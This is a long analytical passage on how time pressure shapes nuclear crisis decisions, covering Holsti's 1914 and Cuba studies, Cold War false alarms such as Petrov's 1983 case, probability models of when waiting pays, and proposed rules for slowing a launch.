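*Violencia y hostilidad*, the Spanish version of Holsti, Brody and North's study of 1914, describes their method. They collected documents signed by the leading decision-makers of Britain, France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary between 27 June and 4 August. From these they extracted more than 5,000 "perceptions", each recording who judged whom and what they thought the other was doing. Some 986 expressed hostility between the two alliances. The researchers ranked the intensity of each on a scale from 1 to 9, and did the same for the violence of each side's actions.

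Average hostility in the documents rose from 3.5 to 6.4 for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and from 3.7 to 6.1 for Britain, France and Russia. Hostility had a correlation of 0.64 with violent behaviour, higher than any other attitude measured. That figure needs some caution because it is based on 24 observations, and any two things that grow during a crisis will tend to correlate. The timing is more informative, because hostility had been rising steadily before any army mobilised, so at first leaders were reacting to threats and diplomatic moves rather than to troops.

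Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, tested whether leaders under growing stress would mention time more often as a factor in their decisions, and whether they would worry more about the immediate future than the distant one. He compared the last week of the crisis, from 29 July, with the month before it. During that week, he writes, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could land a rapid, crippling blow and meant to do so. None of the states could do this, so the deadline was partly imaginary, but it still hurried the leaders.

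Leaders also came to believe they had only one option. Holsti partly attributes this to rigid mobilisation plans. The Kaiser tried at the last minute to send the German army only against Russia, but his chief of staff told him this was impossible because an army of a million men couldn't improvise. Meanwhile, the Kaiser was telling the Tsar that the Tsar could still prevent the disaster. A leader who thinks that only his opponent has a choice has little reason to pause, because he expects his opponent to do so.

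The findings on Cuba were almost the opposite. In *Measuring Affect and Action in Inter National Reaction Models*, Holsti, Brody and North (1964) report that each side in 1962 read the other's actions fairly accurately and responded at a similar level. When one side tried to delay or reverse the escalation, the other generally recognised this and answered in kind.

The leaders of 1914 had more time than Kennedy and Khrushchev did. The European crisis lasted 37 days, from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to Britain's entry into the war, nearly three times as long as the thirteen days of the 1962 crisis. But the governments did little in the early weeks. When Holsti and his colleagues divided their documents into twelve roughly equal batches, the fourteen days from 3 July filled one batch, and so did the single day of 26 July. Many officials thought the trouble would pass. By the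 time they took it seriously, they had only a few days left.

Holsti concluded from this that the ability to delay a response helps only if leaders think waiting is better than acting and believe that their opponent thinks so too. Both leaders seem to have met that condition in 1962, but hardly anyone did in late July 1914.

The comparison leaves much room for doubt because it has only two cases, and they differ in much more than time. Nuclear weapons gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a far stronger reason to hold back than leaders had in 1914, and each had to manage one opponent instead of a chain of alliances. Holsti also cites the sociologist Theodore Abel, who had earlier studied many wars and concluded that governments coolly calculate the decision to fight long before the fighting starts. If Abel was right about 1914, more time in the final week would have changed little.

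### Four false alarms

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning radar had mistaken an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile launched from a submarine off the Oregon coast. Odom told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five ...", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

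Four other alarms are better known, and people had little more time in any of them.

| Alarm | Time available | What people checked | Why they doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Three to seven minutes for the president, by Brzezinski's reckoning | Satellites and radars | Working sensors showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, United States | A few minutes, if the submarine missiles had been real | Direct sensor data and other command posts' screens | The numbers followed no pattern and the screens disagreed |
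| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Perhaps 20 minutes before impact | Equipment, software and the satellite's visual picture | Few missiles, nothing visible, and a new system |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Commonly put at about ten minutes | Uncertain | Uncertain |

In November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet strike somehow got into the live display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning centre. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw the recognisable pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

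Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave Carter an account twelve days later or less, in a memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed things that didn't fit. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, yet the radars that should have seen them were working and had detected nothing. The satellites hadn't seen any launches either. A conference of the command posts declared the alarm false in under six minutes. (A headline on a later National Security Archive page has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway", which contradicts Brown unless it is a slip.)

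Brzezinski's experience, which may have been on that same night, shows that waiting a few minutes can give officials time to check a warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints the account that Robert Gates, later a CIA director, heard from him. Odom woke Brzezinski to say that 250 missiles were coming. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called again and raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing.

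Waiting helped here because new information arrived and changed Brzezinski's mind, not because he used the time to think again. He was already convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he had asked Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. Waiting was also a risk, because if the attack had been real, the president would have lost those minutes. The date of the calls is uncertain, but Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980.

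Accounts also differ on how far the military went in 1979. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote his memo within days and had access to the records, but he was also trying to reassure Carter.

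### How a broken chip led to a rule about waiting

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, reconstructs the alarm of June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their planes with orders to start the engines.

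The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After another interval, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own staff couldn't see what they were sending.

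Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the numbers made no sense as an attack, the command posts were receiving different data, and the sensors had detected nothing. It was lucky that the errors were so easy to spot. If a fault had sent every command post the same plausible attack data, as the test software had seven months earlier, only the sensors would have shown that the attack wasn't real.

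The procedure continued even after people had recognised the error. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the head of NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because launching it was a normal part of the conference that officers had called to end the incident.

Officials then added a deliberate delay. Under the old instructions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command alerted the bomber force at any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's message with data coming directly from the sensors. Later that month, the Joint Chiefs barred moving forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a military history in the National Security Archive.

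Hart and Goldwater didn't think it had been a mistake to start the bombers' engines early. Bombers have very few minutes to escape an attack on their bases, and starting their engines is still far from launching an attack. The senators were more worried that the command posts had seemed confused after they identified the error, and asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were looking for the source of the false one.

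### What Petrov did, and what he didn't have to do

The most famous false alarm is the Soviet one of 1983. In the usual account, which Messmer (2025) repeats in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, satellites indicated five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saved the world by deciding that the alarm was false and not reporting an attack.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how Stanislav Petrov's crew checked its equipment and software during the 1983 false alarm and found nothing wrong. The operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which showed no launch. Petrov also doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and knew that the satellite system was new and prone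 to errors. An investigation later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

But people above Petrov could also have caught the false alarm. The system had already sent it up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, which received alarms fairly regularly. Podvig finds no sign that anyone there was ready to treat this one as real, and thinks the staff would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov.

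Soviet procedure also left much more time than the American timetable that Blair described. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would have set up a call with the country's leaders, who could then have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This command only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders could order retaliation.

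Soviet planners didn't choose this procedure out of patience alone. Their radars couldn't see incoming missiles early enough to make launch on warning practical. They also expected enough weapons to survive an attack. One document assumed that about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would remain and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. With those expectations, a Soviet leader had less to lose by waiting than an American president who feared for the silos. (Russian doctrine since 2020 has mentioned launching on reliable warning data, so a leader today may face a different procedure.)

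Accounts of the January 1995 incident have also become less dramatic. Norway launched a scientific rocket towards the North Pole that was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site, and a Russian radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to the military leadership.

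Podvig doubts that the nuclear briefcases were active that day. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. A command centre in Moscow does seem to have heard about the rocket. But if Yeltsin made no decision, the case isn't evidence that he decided well under pressure.

### The dispute over Able Archer

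In November 1983, weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer. Brookings describes it as a close call. Soviet intelligence saw NATO forces loading dummy warheads and couldn't tell they were fake, so Soviet forces readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, noticed this and advised against responding in kind.

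The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports that an American intelligence review board later concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack. The board pointed to the unprecedented scale and the timing of military activity in the Soviet bloc. Some historians think that later accounts exaggerate the danger. A military can take precautions without expecting an attack, and much of the argument depends on what a few men in Moscow privately believed. If Perroots did prevent an escalation, he did it by leaving American forces as they were, which did no harm because no attack was coming.

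### Time, judgement, procedure or luck

All the nuclear crises in this record ended without nuclear war, so it is hard to learn from them what prevented one. If hasty and patient leaders had both got through their crises safely, people would credit haste in some cases and patience in others. The 1914 case is valuable partly because it ended in war, but nobody involved had nuclear weapons.

The incidents also have other explanations. In 1983 Petrov used good judgement, but the procedure he was following called for waiting anyway. In the mid-1970s, Podvig reports, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. The operators disobeyed standard procedure by doing so, and their low opinion of their equipment probably helped.

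Luck is harder to rule out. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if a political crisis had put officers on edge. Petrov's case is weak evidence against this, since he doubted the alarm during a very tense period. Sagan also thinks defence officials took too much comfort from each escape. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, similarly wrote in 1979 that he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

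The evidence is uneven. Kennedy's meetings are on tape, but Podvig has almost no official documents on the Soviet alarms. He relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, in which people may remember themselves as calmer or more decisive than they were.

Having a week to deliberate in October 1962 probably changed the American decision, because the first day's plans, Kennedy's own account and the later disagreements all support this conclusion. The alarms support only the narrower claim that a few minutes were enough when people could check an independent sensor and were allowed to disbelieve the first one. Separating the effect of time from everything else would take many similar crises with different deadlines, but there have been only a handful, and no two were much alike.

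## When does waiting pay, and which rules make it safe to wait?

Waiting makes sense when the information it may bring is worth more than what a real attack would destroy in the meantime. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers needed only a few minutes to learn that the radars and satellites had detected nothing. Simple probability shows why that information was so valuable, and what a government would have to change to make waiting safe when the missiles might be real.

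### Why most alarms from a good sensor are false

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on any given night is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of nights without an attack.

Over a million nights there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be real, so when an officer sees an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 1 percent. The chance is this low, even with a very good sensor, because attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

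A second, independent sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. A second alarm therefore raises the chance of an attack to 49.5 percent, and a third raises it to 99.0 percent.

| Alarms so far | Independent sensors | One false alarm in ten has a cause that fools every sensor | Independent sensors, during a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
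| 2 | 49.5% | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 8.8% | 99.99% |

The value of later alarms as evidence depends on the sensors being independent. If even one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that triggers every sensor, the second alarm raises the chance of a real attack to only 8 percent, and the third adds half a percentage point. If every false alarm had a shared cause, later alarms would not change the chance at all.

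In 1980 the American system had some protection against shared faults. Hart and Goldwater report that data from the satellites and some coastal radars went straight to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD's computers. Officers could compare the two versions and catch a computer fault. But a satellite fault would have shown up on the screens at all four posts, so agreement among them would have been no better evidence of an attack than a single post's alarm. Officers needed the radars to catch that kind of error.

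A sensor that reports nothing can be as informative as one that raises an alarm. In the example, if one sensor raises an alarm and another working sensor that should have seen an attack reports nothing, the two cancel out and the chance of an attack goes back to 1 in 10,000.

The right-hand column is for a crisis in which officers already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. A single alarm raises that chance to about 1 in 2. Wright notes that tensions were low in November 1979, so officers were sceptical of the display from the start.

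Warning procedures may also become less strict in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could lead to war between the United States and Russia. According to its appendix, one type of sensor is enough for a high-confidence warning during a crisis, and losing a sensor to presumed enemy action counts as a sign of attack. These rules have some logic, since an enemy might begin by blinding the radars. But relying on one type of sensor removes the independent check when people are most ready to believe a false alarm.

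### Two possible threats a week

American warning teams had to sort possible threats from a much larger number of routine events. According to Hart and Goldwater, from January 1979 to June 1980 the teams held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor detections or changes to the sensors themselves, none of which were alarms of an attack. Officers conferred another 147 times, about twice a week, because a detection might have been a threat to North America.

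Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three were the false alarms of October 1979, November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The other was on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine training area near the Kuril Islands and the projected impact area of one looked unusual. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the last stage, which brings in the president.

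The count of equipment errors is less complete. NORAD officials thought computer or communications faults sent out false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no records before June 1980. The National Security Archive has since found a mention of another false alert in May or June of that year, the details of which are still classified.

These figures can seem reassuring. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. A commentator in Warrior Maven argues that talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated, given that no missile attack conference was held. TIME reports that Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in 1980 there was no chance that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irretrievable action.

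The filtering worked, but 147 cases are too few to show how well it would work on a harder case or how likely an alarm is to be real. Even if 2 percent of such alarms were real, a run of 147 without an attack would happen about one time in twenty.

Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but the sensors would then miss more attacks. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) uses the example of a seagull on a radar screen. The less evidence a country needs before it treats a blip as a bomber, the more seagulls it will mistake for bombers. More money can reduce both errors, but for any given system, reducing one increases the other.

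### How sure does a leader have to be?

Suppose a leader has to act now or not at all. Let D be the loss that the leader avoids by acting at once on a real attack, W the loss from acting on a false one, and p the probability that the attack is real. Acting is the better choice if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

p > W / (W + D)

If W is nine times D, the leader has to be more than 90 percent sure, and three independent alarms are enough. If W is 99 times D, the threshold is 99 percent. Three alarms give 98.98 percent before rounding, so they are no longer enough.

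The same threshold appears in early work on why a frightened government might start a nuclear war. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called it the "critical risk", the probability of being attacked at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He calculated it by dividing the gap in value between peace and striking first (W) by the gap between peace and being struck first (W + D). Schelling gives an equivalent ratio in a footnote, comparing the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly failing to attack.

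W and D are harder to estimate. A leader who fired at a country that hadn't attacked would almost certainly start a real nuclear war, so W is enormous. D may be smaller than it first seems, because the warheads already in flight will land whatever the leader does. Launching at once lets the leader use the missiles in silos before they are destroyed, and may destroy some enemy weapons still on the ground. A W-to-D ratio of 99 to 1 seems plausible for a country with submarines safely at sea. D is larger for a country that could lose all its weapons, or everyone able to order their use.

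The formula also leaves out deterrence. An enemy may be less likely to attack if it knows that a country will launch on warning. That would lower the starting probability of 1 in 10,000, and it could in principle justify a policy that looks reckless once an alarm has sounded. Nobody knows how large this effect is.

### When one more report is worth the delay

Leaders can often wait for more evidence instead of deciding at once. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* explains a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945 for when to stop collecting evidence. For each new piece of evidence, the observer works out how much more likely it would be under one explanation than under the other, takes the logarithm of that ratio and adds it to a running total. The observer keeps collecting evidence until the total passes an upper or a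 lower limit, and then decides.

In the example, the probability of an attack starts at 1 in 10,000, which is about −4 in base-10 log odds. An alarm is 99 times as likely during an attack as on a quiet night, so each alarm adds about 2. A silent sensor subtracts about 2. Two alarms therefore bring the total to roughly 0, or even odds, and a third brings it to nearly +2.

Without a deadline, the best evidence limits for making a decision stay fixed. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu modelled decisions in which time may run out, with a small penalty for each moment of delay and a larger one for missing the deadline. They proved that, for a large class of deadlines, the best limits move towards each other and eventually meet. An observer should therefore settle for weaker evidence as time runs out, and doing so is not necessarily a sign of panic.

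Frazier and Yu treated both wrong answers as equally bad, so in their model the limits meet at a probability of 50 percent. For a nuclear alarm, they would meet at W/(W + D). This formula gives the certainty required at the last moment, so a leader who still has time should ask for more.

For example, suppose there are three alarms and W is nine times as large as D. The leader is past the 90 percent threshold, but there is still a 1 percent chance of a disastrous mistake, so the expected loss from acting is about 0.092D. If the delay itself caused no loss, waiting for a fourth independent sensor to report would reduce the expected loss to about 0.011D. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the delay loses more than about 8 percent of what an immediate launch would save.

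In a real missile attack, the harm from delay would rise suddenly. On Blair's timetable, the president has to decide by minute 17. Waiting for a radar report that arrives at minute 15 does very little harm, but if the report arrives at minute 19, waiting for it may mean losing the silo missiles.

How long a country can wait depends partly on its own response plans. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst who has to choose when to alert a superior. The analyst balances the risk of a false alert against that of a missed one, given the lead time the response plans assume. A plan that takes longer to carry out may force the analyst to warn earlier, on weaker evidence.

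Frazier and Yu's result has an important exception, because their proof assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as giving the wrong answer. If missing it is less bad than that, letting the deadline pass may be better, and the range of evidence that justifies waiting may widen. A country that can still retaliate tomorrow is close to this position, because missing a deadline at minute 17 would do it little harm.

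### The case for haste

There are serious arguments for acting quickly. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could quickly destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. The country would then depend on whatever had survived, mainly aircraft that had taken off in time. They saw a "high premium" on using the minutes before the first impact. A president who waits to be certain of an attack may lose contact with the forces in the same explosion that confirms it.

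Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is dangerous because striking first seems to bring a large advantage. If striking an hour earlier brought no advantage, a leader could wait for better evidence. But if striking earlier does bring an advantage, each leader also has to worry that the other feels the same pressure to strike.

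Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He pictured a householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Even if neither wants to shoot, each may do so because he fears the other is about to.

Two rational players' fears of surprise attack do not necessarily feed on each other, as Schelling (1958) showed in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper. In his example, as it appears in *The Strategy of Conflict*, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side knows there is a 20 percent chance that the other will attack irrationally, both still do better by holding back, and both know it, so their fears do not escalate. If either side's chance of attacking irrationally rises above 50 percent, both attack at once.

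The formula for acting also gives 50 percent, because W and D are both 0.5 here. Fear determines the choice only once it reaches the threshold.

Schelling found two ways in which fear could grow more gradually. In the first, a frightened person is more likely to shoot, which frightens the other person more. In the second, an unreliable warning system increases the fear, even if both leaders are calm. When one side thinks an attack has become more likely, it sets its system to require less evidence. That raises the chance that it will attack because of a false alarm, so the other side has more to fear and does the same.

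Both sides end up worse off than if they had left their warning systems unchanged. Schelling calculated that two sides equally likely to launch a deliberate attack might even do better with no warning systems at all. But they would struggle to enforce any agreement to react less quickly to warnings, because neither can see how long the other would wait to be sure of an attack.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or in haste. Schelling's argument explains why a leader may be right to hurry during a crisis, and it is also a strong reason to remove that advantage before a crisis begins. If governments don't, they may look for other ways to protect their ability to retaliate. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of essays, says that new threats to nuclear forces could push states towards launch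 on warning. States could also let commanders in the field use nuclear weapons without a fresh order, which would protect against the loss of the leadership but let more people decide whether to use the weapons.

### Rules that make waiting cheaper

The rules that people have proposed for slowing a nuclear decision work on different parts of the problem.

| Rule | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
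| Survivable forces | Lowers D, because weapons remain after a first strike | Money, and sometimes more accidents |
| Ending launch on warning | Rules out firing before impact, so the country accepts the loss of D | Missiles in silos |
| Lowered alert | Lengthens the time between an order and a launch | A possible race to restore readiness |
| Warheads stored apart | Lengthens it further, perhaps to hours or days | Storage sites become targets |
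| Two kinds of sensor | Moves p towards 0 or 1 | Minutes of decision time |
| Two-person rule | Makes an unauthorised launch less likely | One person may block a valid order |
| A second official's consent | Adds another judgement of p, W and D | The official may be unreachable or dead |
| Fisher's proposal | Makes W harder for the president to ignore | The president may never fire |

Survivable forces come first because they make most of the other rules easier to adopt. Ellsberg recommended replacing vulnerable weapons with submarines, bombers kept in the air, and missiles in hardened silos or on mobile launchers. If an enemy would do no better by striking first than by striking second, its D is zero, and it should prefer to wait even if certain that an attack is coming.

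Some weapons make waiting riskier. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to deterrence. But they would have been useful in an American first strike, so Soviet leaders would have had more to lose by waiting and would have needed less evidence of a coming American strike before attacking.

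Survivable forces are expensive, and some may have more accidents. Bombers constantly kept in the air with nuclear weapons, for example, will sometimes crash. Schelling replied that a system can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. If some of the bombers are safely in the air, nobody has to rush a decision about an ambiguous alarm, and the other side can relax a little too. He also saw a conflict with disarmament, because a country that cuts its arsenal too far may have to hurry to use what is left.

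A government can also give its rival's leaders less reason to fear for their forces. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* examines wars that begin when one country misreads an event as an attack. According to Baum's (2020) summary, it recommends that the United States consider adjusting its forces so that they pose less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. The United States would lose some of its ability to destroy Russian weapons if war came anyway, but a Russian leader facing a false alarm would have less reason to fire.

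Ending launch on warning goes further, because the country promises to absorb the first explosions. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges the major nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Critics can object that ending launch on warning would tempt an enemy to attack the silos. The usual reply is that the enemy would still face retaliation from submarines. The enemy also couldn't be sure that a president would keep the promise, though that uncertainty makes the promise less reassuring. The New START treaty expired in February 2026. If Russia and the United States now deploy more warheads, the silos may become more vulnerable, which both supporters and opponents of launch on warning could cite as support.

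### Rules that make it harder to act

Forces on lower alert need longer to launch, so a false alarm may be over before anyone can act on it. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the risk of inadvertent war fell when each country lowered its alert for part of the time. It also fell when submarines stayed further from the other country's coast, which gave that country longer to check an alarm. In its summary of the study, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cautions against taking these steps before assessing how they would affect other risks, including deliberate war.

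If both sides raise their alert levels again when a crisis starts, each may see the other's preparations as the start of an attack. Schelling was equally worried about the end of a crisis. The country that stands down first is briefly exposed to the other, so both may stay on high alert after the reason for it has gone. He suggested that governments plan beforehand how to stand down together.

Storing warheads apart from their missiles is a stricter version of the same idea. Crews would have to move and fit the warheads before firing, which nobody could do within the half hour of Blair's attack scenario. But a few storage sites could make an inviting target, and moving warheads by convoy during a crisis could alarm the other side. Supporters can reply that a visible convoy gives the other side far more notice than an unexpected launch. The rule would also be hard to apply to submarines on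 patrol, which are useful only if they carry their warheads. A country could store the warheads for its land-based missiles and keep its submarines armed, but it would still depend on strict control of weapons that are ready to fire.

Requiring confirmation by two kinds of sensor has fewer drawbacks, though waiting for the radars may take up much of the decision time. In the example, a second report changes the odds by a factor of 99 either way, and few other uses of those minutes could change them as much. If the second sensor is lost, it would be safer to treat its report as missing information unless there is separate evidence of what happened to it. The argument for allowing exceptions in a crisis is that an enemy may have destroyed the sensor.

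Other rules require more people to be involved, rather than more evidence. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, James Johnson (2023) distinguishes positive control, which ensures that weapons fire when the proper authority orders it, from negative control, which prevents their use otherwise. Strengthening one can weaken the other. According to an article in War on the Rocks, training crews intensively for a surprise attack could make procedures favour firing and raise the risk of an unnecessary nuclear war.

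The two-person rule is a form of negative control that requires two people to act together before anyone can launch or handle a weapon. It protects against one officer who is disturbed, careless or disloyal. It does little to prevent a launch based on a false alarm, because neither officer is responsible for judging the warning. One officer could also hold up a valid order, though not in the American missile force, where other crews can launch the same missiles.

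Requiring a second official to agree to the president's order would add a real judgement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the president and the official would each approve a launch in 10 percent of false alarms and 90 percent of real attacks. If they judged independently, requiring both to approve would reduce launches to 1 percent of false alarms, but also to 81 percent of real attacks. If the official always deferred to the president, the rates would stay at 10 and 90 percent.

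The official might also be hard to find, as advisers have been in exercises, or might die in the first strike. The rule could require the official's consent only when no attack is under way, since a president considering first use usually has time for another conversation. But that would not protect against a false alarm, because the president would believe an attack had begun. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security* notes that several proposed laws would limit the president's authority, and that an executive order could too.

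*The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a 1981 proposal by Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, to put the nuclear launch code in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president and carry a butcher knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer personally. Fisher wanted the president to see one innocent person die before ordering an attack that would kill millions.

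In the mid-1980s, the physicist Owen Chamberlain made a gentler proposal. The 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a relative to live in the other. This would give them a personal reason not to attack, but it wouldn't slow down a launch.

Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and "He might never push the button." They had a point, because the volunteer would make the deaths from a launch vivid but not the deaths that a credible threat of retaliation might prevent. But giving the order in a short coded message may also distort judgement, by making the deaths from a launch feel remote. Fisher's proposal would improve the decision only if presidents now give W too little weight, and no one has been able to test whether they do.

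## What does time pressure do to the way people judge a threat?

Threat perception is a judgement about what an opponent can do and what it intends to do. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer expressed it as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so a rival believed to have no means of attacking, or no wish to, does not seem threatening. In a nuclear crisis each side already knows roughly what weapons the other has, but intent is harder to judge because satellites and radar cannot measure it.

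People who have to judge quickly generally decide on less evidence, which makes them less accurate and more influenced by what they already expected. Laboratory experiments support this fairly well. The evidence that haste would push a president towards a launch is much weaker, partly because the best-documented nuclear experiments changed the options people saw rather than the time they had.

### Trading accuracy for speed

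Wald's rule for collecting evidence is to continue until the evidence for one conclusion reaches a set limit, and someone in a hurry uses a lower limit. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects false alarms.

Suppose an observer must judge whether an object is dangerous or harmless. The object is harmless, and the observer receives a series of hints about it, each of which is right 60 percent of the time. A patient observer decides when the hints for one answer outnumber those for the other by six, and a hurried observer decides when the difference is two. Either might start with a suspicion that the object is dangerous, which counts as much as one hint that it is.

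| Observer | Hints needed on average, without suspicion | False alarms without suspicion | False alarms with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (lead of six) | 25 | 8% | 12% |
| Hurried (lead of two) | 4 | 31% | 58% |

The same small suspicion raises the patient observer's false-alarm rate by 4 percentage points and the hurried observer's by 28, so haste and suspicion together cause more false alarms than either does alone. Some suspicion is justified, because an attack is more likely during a crisis than in calm times. It becomes a problem when it comes from something else, such as anger or a stereotype.

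Time pressure also changes which information people look at. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles whose details were hidden in boxes on a screen, and recorded which boxes they opened. Under mild time pressure people mostly worked faster, but under severe pressure they concentrated on part of the information and ignored the rest. This was often sensible, because applying a rough rule to all the most important information can lead to a better choice than starting a thorough calculation and running out of time.

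Other shortcuts are harder to defend. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found in 1983 that people under time pressure relied more on what they first learned about a person and adjusted less when later information conflicted with it. A president would risk the same error, because the first confidence report arrives several minutes before radar data could contradict it.

### Half-second deadlines and ten-minute delays

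Keith Payne's *Prejudice and Perception* (2001) reports the best-known experiment on haste and threat. Students saw a Black or a white face for a fifth of a second, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and had to say which object it was. With no deadline they made few mistakes, though they recognised guns faster after a Black face. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. The bias was present in both versions, but under the deadline it led to errors, as the hurried observer's suspicion does in the example above. Other laboratories have found this weapon bias many times, mostly with students.

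Anger can have a similar effect. Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno asked participants to decide quickly whether a man was armed. They reported in *Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (2010) that angry participants were more likely than those in a neutral mood to see a gun that wasn't there. Fewer researchers seem to have tested this result.

Earlier research suggests that frightened people overestimate risks and become cautious, while angry people do the opposite. If this holds, it matters for nuclear crises, because military officers expect to be angry. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott describe a survey about an imagined attack on the United States. In their military sample, 89 percent expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29 percent high levels of fear. These officers were only predicting their feelings, though, and a real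 warning might frighten them more than they expect.

Time pressure also affects the risks people accept. Michael Kirchler and colleagues (2017) ran financial experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some had to choose within seven seconds, and others had to wait at least seven or 20 seconds. The hurried group took more risks when they stood to lose money and seemed to take fewer when they stood to gain, though the evidence for the second effect was weaker. A leader who hears that missiles are coming faces only losses, but the experiments don't show whether haste would favour a launch. Launching and waiting are both gambles, and a president might see either one as the risky choice.

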